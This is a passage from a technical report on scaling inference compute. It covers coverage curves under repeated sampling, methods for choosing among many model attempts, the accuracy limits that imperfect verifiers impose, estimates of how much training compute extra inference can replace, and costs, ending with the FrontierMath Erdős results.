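The exponent can be understood without the full proof. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/k and failed those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p under 1/k. Integrating a density of pᵇ⁻¹ from zero to 1/k gives an amount proportional to k⁻ᵇ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) turns this into a short derivation by substituting z = pk into the integral.

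A smaller b means more problems have success rates very close to zero, and extra attempts bring slower progress. The table uses the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for three of the Pythia models on MATH. Its last column gives the factor by which the number of attempts must increase to halve −log c.

| Model | b | Coverage at 1 attempt | At 100 | At 10,000 | Factor to halve −log c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
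| Pythia-70M | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% | 36 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.315 | 0.4% | 28% | 74% | 9 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% | 6.5 |

These percentages come from the fitted curves, which are approximate. For Pythia-160M, the curve gives 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000 attempts, while the measured values were 0.27% and 57%.

In these fits, the exponent b rises with size across the Pythia models, so a larger model starts higher and also gains faster from extra attempts. Brown and colleagues had noticed that models from one family seemed to share a single curve, shifted left or right on the logarithmic axis. For the Pythia models this holds only approximately, because an exact shift would give them all the same b.

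*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a second case, in which nearly impossible problems are so rare in a benchmark that the failure rate falls faster than any power of k, the number of attempts. If every problem has at least some fixed, nonzero success rate, the failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single problem.

### An imaginary benchmark

The Beta distribution is a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose that a model's success rates follow the Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1. The density is then 0.5·p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5, and the share of problems with a success rate below any value x is √x. A tenth of the problems have a success rate under 1 in 100, and a hundredth of them have one under 1 in 10,000. The unsolved share after k attempts is

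$$\frac{\Gamma(1.5)\,\Gamma(k+1)}{\Gamma(k+1.5)} \approx \frac{0.886}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The table compares this benchmark with two others. In the first, every problem has a success rate of 1/3. The second is the Beta benchmark with a tenth of its problems replaced by impossible ones.

| Attempts | Beta(0.5, 1) | Every problem at 1/3 | Beta with a tenth impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 30% |
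| 10 | 73% | 98% | 66% |
| 100 | 91% | almost 100% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 97% | almost 100% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 99% | almost 100% | 89% |

In the Beta column, the first 99 extra attempts per problem add 58 percentage points, and the next 9,900 add only 8. Each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts as the one before. Single-attempt scores don't distinguish the first two benchmarks, but a few extra attempts separate them completely.

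### How far the curve can be trusted

The power law depends on both the model and the set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it appears so often partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to write about a neat pattern. The tasks a company or a scientist cares about may not have the same spread, so an exponent measured on MATH may not apply to them.

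Even on the same benchmark, the far end of the curve depends on very few problems. On a 128-problem version of the Beta benchmark, only about one problem would have a success rate below 1 in 10,000, so the curve beyond 10,000 attempts would depend mostly on that problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a better way to forecast coverage than extending the fitted line. They fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, allowing for those with no successes yet, and then use it to calculate coverage for any number of attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary curve fitting. But the forecaster must still choose the type of distribution, and that choice determines the assumed success rates of problems the model has not yet solved.

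*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that this gap doesn't close even with an unlimited supply of problems. Expanding (1 − p)ᵏ gives powers of p up to pᵏ, but n attempts per problem reveal the averages of those powers only up to pⁿ. In the simplest case, a tester makes one attempt at each of a million problems and a third succeed. The success rate could be 1/3 on every problem, in which case ten attempts would solve 98% of them, or it could be 1 on a third of the problems and 0 on the rest, in which case coverage would stay at 33% however many attempts were made. The paper argues that readers should see forecasts beside the full range of curves that fit the same data.

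### Problems that never fall

A model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. But experiments set limits that reduce some of these probabilities to zero. Brown and colleagues capped Lean proofs at 200 tokens, so the model could not prove any theorem that needs a longer proof. On CodeContests, they excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5% of the probability, so the model could never write some programs.

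Bay and Yearick (2026) state in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches 1 minus the share of problems the model has zero probability of solving. In the last column of the table, coverage is still rising slowly at 10,000 attempts, but it will never pass 90%.

A very small success rate is hard to tell apart from zero, and for practical purposes it is just as bad. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of showing no success in 10,000 attempts. The Pythia result on CodeContests is stronger evidence than 10,000 failures on one problem, because each model failed about 1.4 million times across 140 problems. Each model's average success rate was therefore almost certainly below about 2 in a million, but we can't tell from this whether ten million attempts per problem would have solved any of them.

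### When attempts resemble each other

The formula for one problem assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a model bases all its attempts on one plan. One plan in ten is sound, and an attempt based on a sound plan succeeds 1% of the time, while the other plans never work. The average success rate per attempt is again 0.001. With a new plan for each attempt, 1,000 attempts again give a 63% chance of at least one success. If they all share one plan, the chance is only 10%, because the plan is unsound nine times out of ten.

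Bay and Yearick prove a general version of this. If the order of the attempts doesn't matter and the series could continue indefinitely, correlation can only lower coverage compared with independent attempts that have the same average success rate. They also measured the correlation in data from Brown and colleagues. Pooling all the problems in a benchmark, they found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same problem for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH. This comes from the spread in difficulty, since two attempts at an easy problem tend to succeed together and two at a hard one tend to fail together. The Beta benchmark has a correlation of 0.4 for the same reason.

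Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between attempts at the same problem beyond what the problem's difficulty explains. They used five sets of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems. A problem's success rate hardly varied from set to set, and they put the remaining correlation at about 0.0007. Repeated draws from one prompt therefore come very close to the formula for independent attempts. The loss in the shared-plan example applies to systems whose attempts branch from a common beginning.

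Attempts informed by earlier ones can also do better than independent ones. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations. Trying each one once always opens it, while 1,000 random guesses open it 63% of the time. A model that sees its failed answers can avoid repeating them, and feedback may show it what went wrong. Brown and colleagues deliberately excluded both benefits by isolating every attempt.

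The models behind these curves all date from 2023 or 2024, and none had the training in long reasoning that began with o1. The same mathematics applies to reasoning models, because they also have some success rate on each problem. But those rates may be distributed quite differently, since reinforcement learning raises the success rate on many problems and might lower it on others. AISI's tests of models from 2025 and 2026 come closest to a newer measurement, but the answers in each run shared one running text, so the formula, which needs success rates for independent attempts, can't be applied to them.

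## How is the right answer picked from many attempts?

A hundred attempts at the cube problem might produce thirty different counts, but the person who asked needs only one. No method of choosing among the attempts can score higher than coverage, and real methods can score far lower.

Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or all but two problems. They tried three ways of choosing a final answer: the most common one, the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

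Coverage on MATH also counts lucky answers, which may explain part of this gap. But Brown and colleagues found valid reasoning in most correct GSM8K attempts, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to select.

### Majority vote

The simplest method returns the most common final answer. It needs no verifier, only a way to tell when two answers are the same. That is easy for whole numbers but harder for programs and essays, because two good ones rarely match word for word.

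Voting works when the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose the model gives only two different answers to a problem and is right 60% of the time. A vote over 101 attempts is then right about 98% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to about 2%, and more attempts lower it further. A correct answer can win with a small share of the votes if the rest are split among many wrong answers, but it usually loses on problems the model solves once in a thousand tries. Coverage rises at large numbers of attempts because of those problems, which explains the plateau.

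Newer models show the same pattern. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 attempts at each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model. The model was right on 75.6% of attempts, and voting raised this only to 78.3%, although at least one attempt was right on 91.7% of the problems. Voting settles on an answer early, so software can save compute by stopping once several attempts in a row agree.

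### Scoring attempts one at a time

A reward model is a network trained to give answers a numerical score. The system uses it to score every attempt and returns the one with the highest score, so a correct answer can be picked even if it appears only once. The reward model needs training examples of good and bad answers, and it often does poorly on tasks unlike those in its training examples.

Picking the highest-scoring attempt also favors wrong attempts that the scorer overrates. If a few wrong attempts in ten thousand get extremely high scores, a pool of ten attempts will probably contain none of them, while a pool of ten thousand will contain several. For example, when Hariri and colleagues selected the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log probability, a common measure of a model's confidence, accuracy fell from 75.6% with one attempt to 65.8% with 80.

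Some reward models score each step of the reasoning instead of the finished answer. This helps locate errors and lets the software abandon weak attempts early and put the compute into better ones. But it may also abandon an attempt that would have succeeded. Hariri and colleagues call a check on unfinished work sound only if work that fails it can't be continued to a correct answer, as when a partly filled puzzle already breaks a rule. Learned step scores generally don't guarantee this, and a chain of thought with an early mistake may still correct itself.

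A developer can also have the model check its own attempts instead of using a separate scorer. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predates the shift to long reasoning. They had the model make 200 attempts at each problem and judge each attempt many times, then averaged the judgements. When the leading attempts had close scores, the model compared them directly.

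| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Self-checking over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200 problems) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140 problems) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Voting produced most of the gain on MATH, but self-checking added much more on the harder sets than it did there. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 attempts gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Self-checking gave that attempt an average score of 98%, compared with 36% for the most common answer and 76% for the best-scoring wrong one. The table shows only one run per method, and solving four more AIME problems is weak evidence. The checking also took a lot of computation. At 50 judgements per attempt, the main run made 10,000 for every problem.

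Zhao and colleagues found that a larger pool of attempts made self-checking more accurate on problems with at least one correct attempt in the pool, even though larger pools also contain more wrong attempts that could confuse the model. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct attempt that is also clearly argued, which the model recognises more easily. Whether extra attempts help or hurt selection therefore depends on whether the highest score rises faster among correct attempts or among wrong ones.

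### Comparing attempts in pairs

When a model scores attempts one at a time, the scores are not directly comparable. It may give 8 out of 10 to a plausible wrong answer and 7 to a correct one because it never sees them together. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models two of their own attempts at once and asked them to rate each. Using these ratings to choose an answer raised accuracy on code and mathematics benchmarks by up to 10% over scoring attempts separately on the same scale. Comparison probably helps because the point where two attempts disagree is a good place to look for an error. Zhao and colleagues note that models often miss mistakes when asked to find them, but do better when told where to look.

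The number of comparisons can become a problem. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes two options. A knockout tournament among n attempts takes n − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair is more accurate but takes n(n − 1)/2. For 64 attempts, the tournament takes 63 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 2,016.

A knockout tournament needs few comparisons, but one wrong judgement can eliminate the correct attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. With their improvements, it did so about 78% of the time. If the only correct attempt out of 64 had a 78% chance of winning each of its six rounds, it would win the tournament 23% of the time. That is far better than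 the 1.6% chance of a random pick, but the correct attempt would still be eliminated 77% of the time.

Researchers have therefore looked for schedules between the two extremes. Singh and colleagues use a Swiss system, as in chess tournaments, pairing attempts with similar records to focus comparisons on close cases. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a ring and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which on average cancels any bias toward either position. They then compare every attempt with the few leaders. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

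The judgements can be improved too. A standard model judge outputs a single score, which Kwok and colleagues found produced ties in 27% of comparisons. They instead average over all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. One comparison was between two attempts to speed up a database query. The correct attempt included a five-minute wait for the original query to finish and a check of the new results against it, while the other included no test on the real database. The judge's output mentioned this difference, but in hedged terms that a rounded score could easily lose. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead uses several judges, each comparing the attempts on one aspect, and combines their votes so that a single judge's mistake need not decide the match.

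Kwok and colleagues reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 with their method. When they pooled attempts from the benchmark's whole leaderboard, 98.9% of tasks had at least one success. That pool combines many systems, so selection errors may not account for the entire gap.

Hariri and colleagues adapted the same averaging to score each attempt on its own. They tested it on 186 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, again with 80 attempts per problem. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also produced one of the four sets of attempts.

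| Model making the attempts | Coverage | Accuracy of the selected answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 |

These gaps are much smaller than the 57-point gap in the MATH experiment, though they come from different models, different problems and far fewer attempts.

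### Unit tests and proof checkers

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They take little compute and don't depend on how persuasive the attempt looks, but somebody has to write them, and they cover only the cases that person thought of. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and the tests rejected some of these solutions on 35 of 122 problems. Some of those problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one.

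A proof checker such as Lean's rejects every invalid proof of the statement it is given. But the problem and the solution must be written in a formal language, and a valid proof is useless if the formal statement mistranslates the question.

If a verifier rejects half of all correct attempts, the user can compensate by making twice as many attempts, but making more attempts doesn't stop a verifier from accepting wrong ones.

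### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose that a share p of attempts is correct, and that the verifier accepts all of these and also a share f of the wrong ones. Out of n attempts, it accepts on average np correct ones and n(1 − p)f wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

$$\frac{np}{np + n(1-p)f} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Making more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. If 1% of attempts are right (p = 0.01) and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), an accepted answer is right 34% of the time. Cutting f to 0.001 raises this to 91%.

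| Success rate per attempt, p | Accepted answers right, f = 0.02 | Accepted answers right, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 9% |

An accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, is below roughly p, the success rate per attempt. A problem takes about 1/p attempts to solve, so moving from problems that need a thousand attempts to ones that need a million requires a verifier that accepts wrong answers about a thousand times less often. This is a serious obstacle to scaling repeated attempts by several more orders of magnitude without something like a proof checker.

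Requiring an answer to pass two checks with independent errors raises the ceiling. If each check has f = 0.02, the combined f is 0.0004, which raises the 34% to 96%. Running the same unit tests twice doesn't help, because they miss the same cases both times. Voting among the accepted answers can also help if the wrong ones differ from each other.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in practice. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose original tests are fairly thin. They let models make attempts until one passed the original tests, then checked whether it was correct using extended versions that other researchers had published with many more tests.

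Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap with those tests.

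Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does harm. They counted a correct accepted program as a gain of 1, a wrong accepted program as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no accepted program as 0, and treated compute as free. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, and with a high enough loss, it was best to make no attempts.

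This happens because tasks vary in difficulty. Later attempts go mostly to tasks with a low p, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With a loss of 4, an accepted answer must be right more than 80% of the time to be worth having. At p = 0.01, f must therefore be below about 0.25%.

These results depend on the tests. Better tests would raise the ceiling, and the extended versions show one way to get them. The best number of attempts also varied, and for some models it was much higher when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. The experiments covered short programs and models from 2024 or earlier. The formula applies in any field, though the false-acceptance rates are specific to these two benchmarks.

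### When checking is easier than solving

Repeated attempts are most useful when a verifier can easily check answers that are hard to find. The 3SAT problem is a standard example. The task is to find values for a set of yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem. But checking a proposed combination takes only a single pass through the list.

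Balachandran, Chen and colleagues show in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* how much a perfect check can add. Taking the best of five attempts instead of the average raised accuracy on 3SAT from 13% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 62% to 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 81% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1. A user could get these gains in practice because a short program can check 3SAT answers.

In their travelling-salesman problems, by contrast, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of points. Checking that a route visits every point and adding up its length is easy, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the shortest one. The researchers could mark answers because they had computed the exact solutions in advance, but a user with a new problem has no such solution to compare against.

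On multiple-choice questions, checking may offer no advantage. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from 48% to 74% when the best of five attempts was counted, but five random guesses among four options would include the right answer 76% of the time, and a verifier would have to know the science to pick it out.

The cube problem also lacks an easy check if the model can't run code. The model can't tell from the number 423,408 alone whether it is correct, so it has to follow the argument or count again by another method. With code, a program can go through all 531,441 colourings in about a second, but doing so solves the problem from scratch.

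Proofs in ordinary language fall in between. A checker can reject a proof by finding one bad step, even if it couldn't write a good proof. Finding no bad step is weaker evidence, because the checker may have missed one. Repeating the check helps if the misses are random. For example, a flaw that each check has only a 5% chance of catching would escape 64 independent checks about 4% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a type of flaw that the checker never notices.

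Models don't automatically have this advantage. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for correct final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious errors. A model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found faults.

### Systems that combine parallel attempts with checking

DeepSeek responded by directly training a verifier to check proofs. Mathematicians graded proofs as sound, sound with minor faults, or fundamentally flawed, and the verifier was trained to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. A verifier can predict the right grade but list faults that don't exist, so a second checker examined whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's grades as the reward. The final model can both write and check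 proofs.

For the hardest problems, it searches as follows:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks.
2. The software keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that found faults.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, and the revisions join the pool.
4. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until one proof passes all 64 checks.

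Shao and colleagues report that human experts graded the resulting proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. This suggests that the checks rarely accept a flawed proof, although the three competitions have only 24 problems in total. The scores reflect both training and search, so they don't show how much the search added.

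The revision step can also help when every attempt is wrong, a case where selection alone must fail. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes a smaller system based on this idea. After choosing a winner, the model repairs the top two attempts using the verifier's criticisms, writes a third solution using a new approach, and chooses again with the original winner still a candidate. This sometimes produced a correct answer when all the initial attempts were wrong.

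Keeping the original attempts matters because rewriting them can destroy correct answers. Singh and colleagues examined a method in which a model repeatedly merges groups of attempts into new ones. Merging can improve the average attempt, but coverage fell with each round on their coding tests because correct answers found in only a few attempts were lost. Their pairwise tournament, which leaves the attempts unchanged, matched or beat merging with fewer model calls.

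Google's Deep Think and the Pro versions of OpenAI's models are commercial products that use parallel reasoning. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek compared their system with the Olympiad version of Deep Think on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems compiled by the Google DeepMind team behind that version. DeepSeek's system did better on the 30 easier problems, and the company calls it competitive on the 30 harder ones. DeepSeek's experts graded its proofs, while the Deep Think scores came from Google DeepMind. Comparing two different models can't show how much either gains from parallel reasoning. Measuring that gain would require scores for the same model with one attempt and with many, along with the compute used for the attempts and the checks.

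## How many orders of magnitude can inference add, and at what price?

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that models could think for much longer than they did. He converted amounts of thinking into hours of his own work. *Tracking AI Progress*, a web page that follows up his forecasts, reproduces this scale.

| Tokens used | Aschenbrenner's equivalent in his own working time | Orders of magnitude above mid-2024 models |
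|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 |

Models have already covered this whole range in tokens. Some reasoning models of early 2025 could write up to 64,000 tokens in one response, and by 2026 AISI was giving models 10 to 30 million tokens per task on several benchmarks.

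The working times have held up much less well. By AISI's rough figures, an hour-long job takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, about four orders of magnitude more than the hundreds of thousands Aschenbrenner gave for a week. Part of the gap arises because AISI counts the text an agent rereads at every step, while Aschenbrenner presumably counted only new thoughts. But he also optimistically assumed that models would need few tokens, about 40 for each minute of human work if we take the bottom of each range.

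### How much training extra inference can replace

The value of extra inference can be measured by how much more training would have given the same result. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a board game won by the first player to connect their own two sides of the board with pieces. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that combines a network for judging moves with a look-ahead tree search. The size of the tree can be changed after training, so training and test-time compute can be varied separately.

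Jones saved copies of the networks at many stages of training, then rated how well a selection of them played on the 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. To reach the same strength, a network trained with ten times the compute needed about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute, until the tree was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected a much smaller increase in test-time compute to make up for the difference in training. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

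These multiples apply to very different quantities. The imaginary model from the start of this report took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 2 × 10¹⁵ for an ordinary answer. If the Hex rate applied to it, ten times the training would add 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP once, and fifteen times the inference would add 2.8 × 10¹⁶ to every answer. Below about two billion answers, the extra inference would use less compute in total. This assumes that the extra training went into more data, so the compute per token stayed the same.

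In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked for similar rates across several techniques. They fitted curves to existing results on language, image and game-playing models, and used them to find which combinations of training and inference compute gave equal performance. Their overall estimates depend heavily on the task.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference | Training it can replace |
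|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failures do no harm | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The impressive figure in the last row is the least secure. It rests on coverage results for competitive programming, and Villalobos and Atkinson extended the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. They say they have low confidence in the result. On an easier set of mathematics problems, coverage levelled off. When the system could submit only ten programs, extra attempts replaced about ten times the training compute but used 28 times the inference compute, and then stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson also found too little data to fit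 a curve for chain of thought, so the study does not directly measure the technique that mattered most a year later.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, cites both studies for the claim that it takes roughly 1,000 times the inference to match 100 times the training. Jones's rate is 15 times the inference for each tenfold increase in training, so a hundredfold increase would require only 225 times. Villalobos and Atkinson give a range of 100 to 1,000 times, so Ord's figure is the top of their range. Their reanalysis of Hex includes a worse rate for weak players, who needed a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training. Extended to a hundredfold increase in training, this would be about 1,600 times the inference, but adding inference stopped making up for less training before that point. Strong players needed less than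 one order of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training.

Ord's earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a milder estimate with a wider range, based on the same studies. In it, ten times the inference is often worth between half an order and one order of magnitude of pre-training. Matching a hundredfold increase in training would then take between 100 and 10,000 times as much inference. The figure of 1,000 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so it is defensible as a rough guess, but not as something both studies found. The choice matters because Ord squares the number to estimate how much reinforcement learning would equal one generation of GPT models. Squaring 1,000 gives a factor of a million, while squaring 225 would give about 50,000.

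In a newer comparison, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports how many inference tokens language models needed to score 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Models in one band of training compute needed 111,300, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's rate. The difference in inference compute may be smaller, because larger models use more compute per token. If the better-trained models were also about three times as large, they used about three times as much compute per token, and the less-trained models used only about five times as much inference compute overall.

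### When the bigger model wins

How much training compute inference can replace depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small language model with one that had about 14 times as many weights. Both had the same total compute, and the small model used the compute saved by its size for extra inference.

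Using the rules of 6N operations per training token and 2N per inference token, the totals are equal when

$$6ND_{\text{pre}} + k \cdot 2ND_{\text{inf}} = M\left(6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of weights in the small model and M is how many times larger the big one is. D_pre is the number of pre-training tokens, the same for both, and D_inf is the number of tokens the model would write over its lifetime if it answered every question once. The small model can multiply its inference by k. Solving for k gives

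$$k = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1)$$

The allowance therefore shrinks as people use the model more. Snell and colleagues tried three levels of use, which for M = 14 give these allowances:

| Inference tokens per pre-training token | Inference the small model may use, compared with one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The test used 500 MATH problems, sorted into five levels by how often the small model solved them unaided. The small model used its compute allowance either to revise its answers or to search through solutions using a model that scored each step. It beat the bigger model on the easier levels and often on the middle ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and pre-training was the better use of compute. Heavy use also favoured the bigger model on hard questions, because a sixteenfold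 compute allowance adds little there.

The best way to use a fixed amount of compute depended on how hard the question was. On easy questions, repeatedly revising one answer worked best, because the first attempt was usually close. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the mix for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched or beat ordinary repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 attempts instead of 256.

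The comparison favors the small model in two ways. The bigger model gave only one answer, although it could have used extra inference too. The study also left out the computation needed to sort the questions, which took 2,048 attempts at each, more than any allowance in the table. However, the small model came from Google's PaLM 2 family of 2023, which predates the training in long reasoning that began with o1, and later models use large inference allowances far better.

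The studies agree that extra inference can replace training compute only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes the useful range as often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. Villalobos and Atkinson didn't expect combined techniques to replace more than about three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, except where answers are easy to check. Within that range, extra inference can preview what a bigger model would do. They point out that a company could run its model this way for its own research, or for a few customers, long before it could afford to do so for everybody.

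### Time and money

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and the provider charges $10 per million. Both numbers are round figures for illustration.

| Tokens | Time in one continuous chain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 minutes | $0.10 |
| 1 million | 2.8 hours | $10 |
| 100 million | 11.6 days | $1,000 |
| 1 billion | 116 days | $10,000 |
| 10 billion | 3.2 years | $100,000 |

For a single chain of thought, time becomes the limit before money does. One that is four orders of magnitude longer than an ordinary answer already takes 11.6 days. A pharmaceutical company could easily spend $100,000 on a useful answer, but it may not want to wait three years for it.

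Running work in parallel shortens the wait, but only where the parts don't depend on each other. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each also come to 100 million tokens and $1,000, and they finish in 17 minutes if they all run at once. Checks on finished attempts can run in parallel too. The tokens within one chain can't, because the model needs each token before it can compute the next, and a revision can't start before the criticism it responds to. The longest sequence of dependent steps therefore determines the wait. A search with ten rounds of 100 parallel attempts, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, uses the same number of tokens and so costs the same $1,000, but it takes 2.8 hours plus the time for checking between rounds.

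Money and chips allow inference compute to grow by several more orders of magnitude in parallel than in series. But the earlier sections suggest that parallel attempts on a hard problem need a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer, and that they can't replace a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

Real bills also differ from the table's figures. Much of an agent's token count comes from rereading earlier text. A model can do this in parallel, much faster than it writes, and providers usually charge less for it. Running code and waiting for its output adds time but no tokens.

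### The Erdős problems

The clearest public accounts of large inference budgets come from a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures he considered important and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and the attempt ends when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

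Epoch AI ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

A pricing error nearly doubled Astra's budget and raised the number of problems it solved from two to three. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually spent $545 to $572. The third result, which cost $405, disproved problem 1, a question about sets of whole numbers that Erdős had posed by 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because it was over the limit.

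Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, bigger budgets and changes to the agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
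| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

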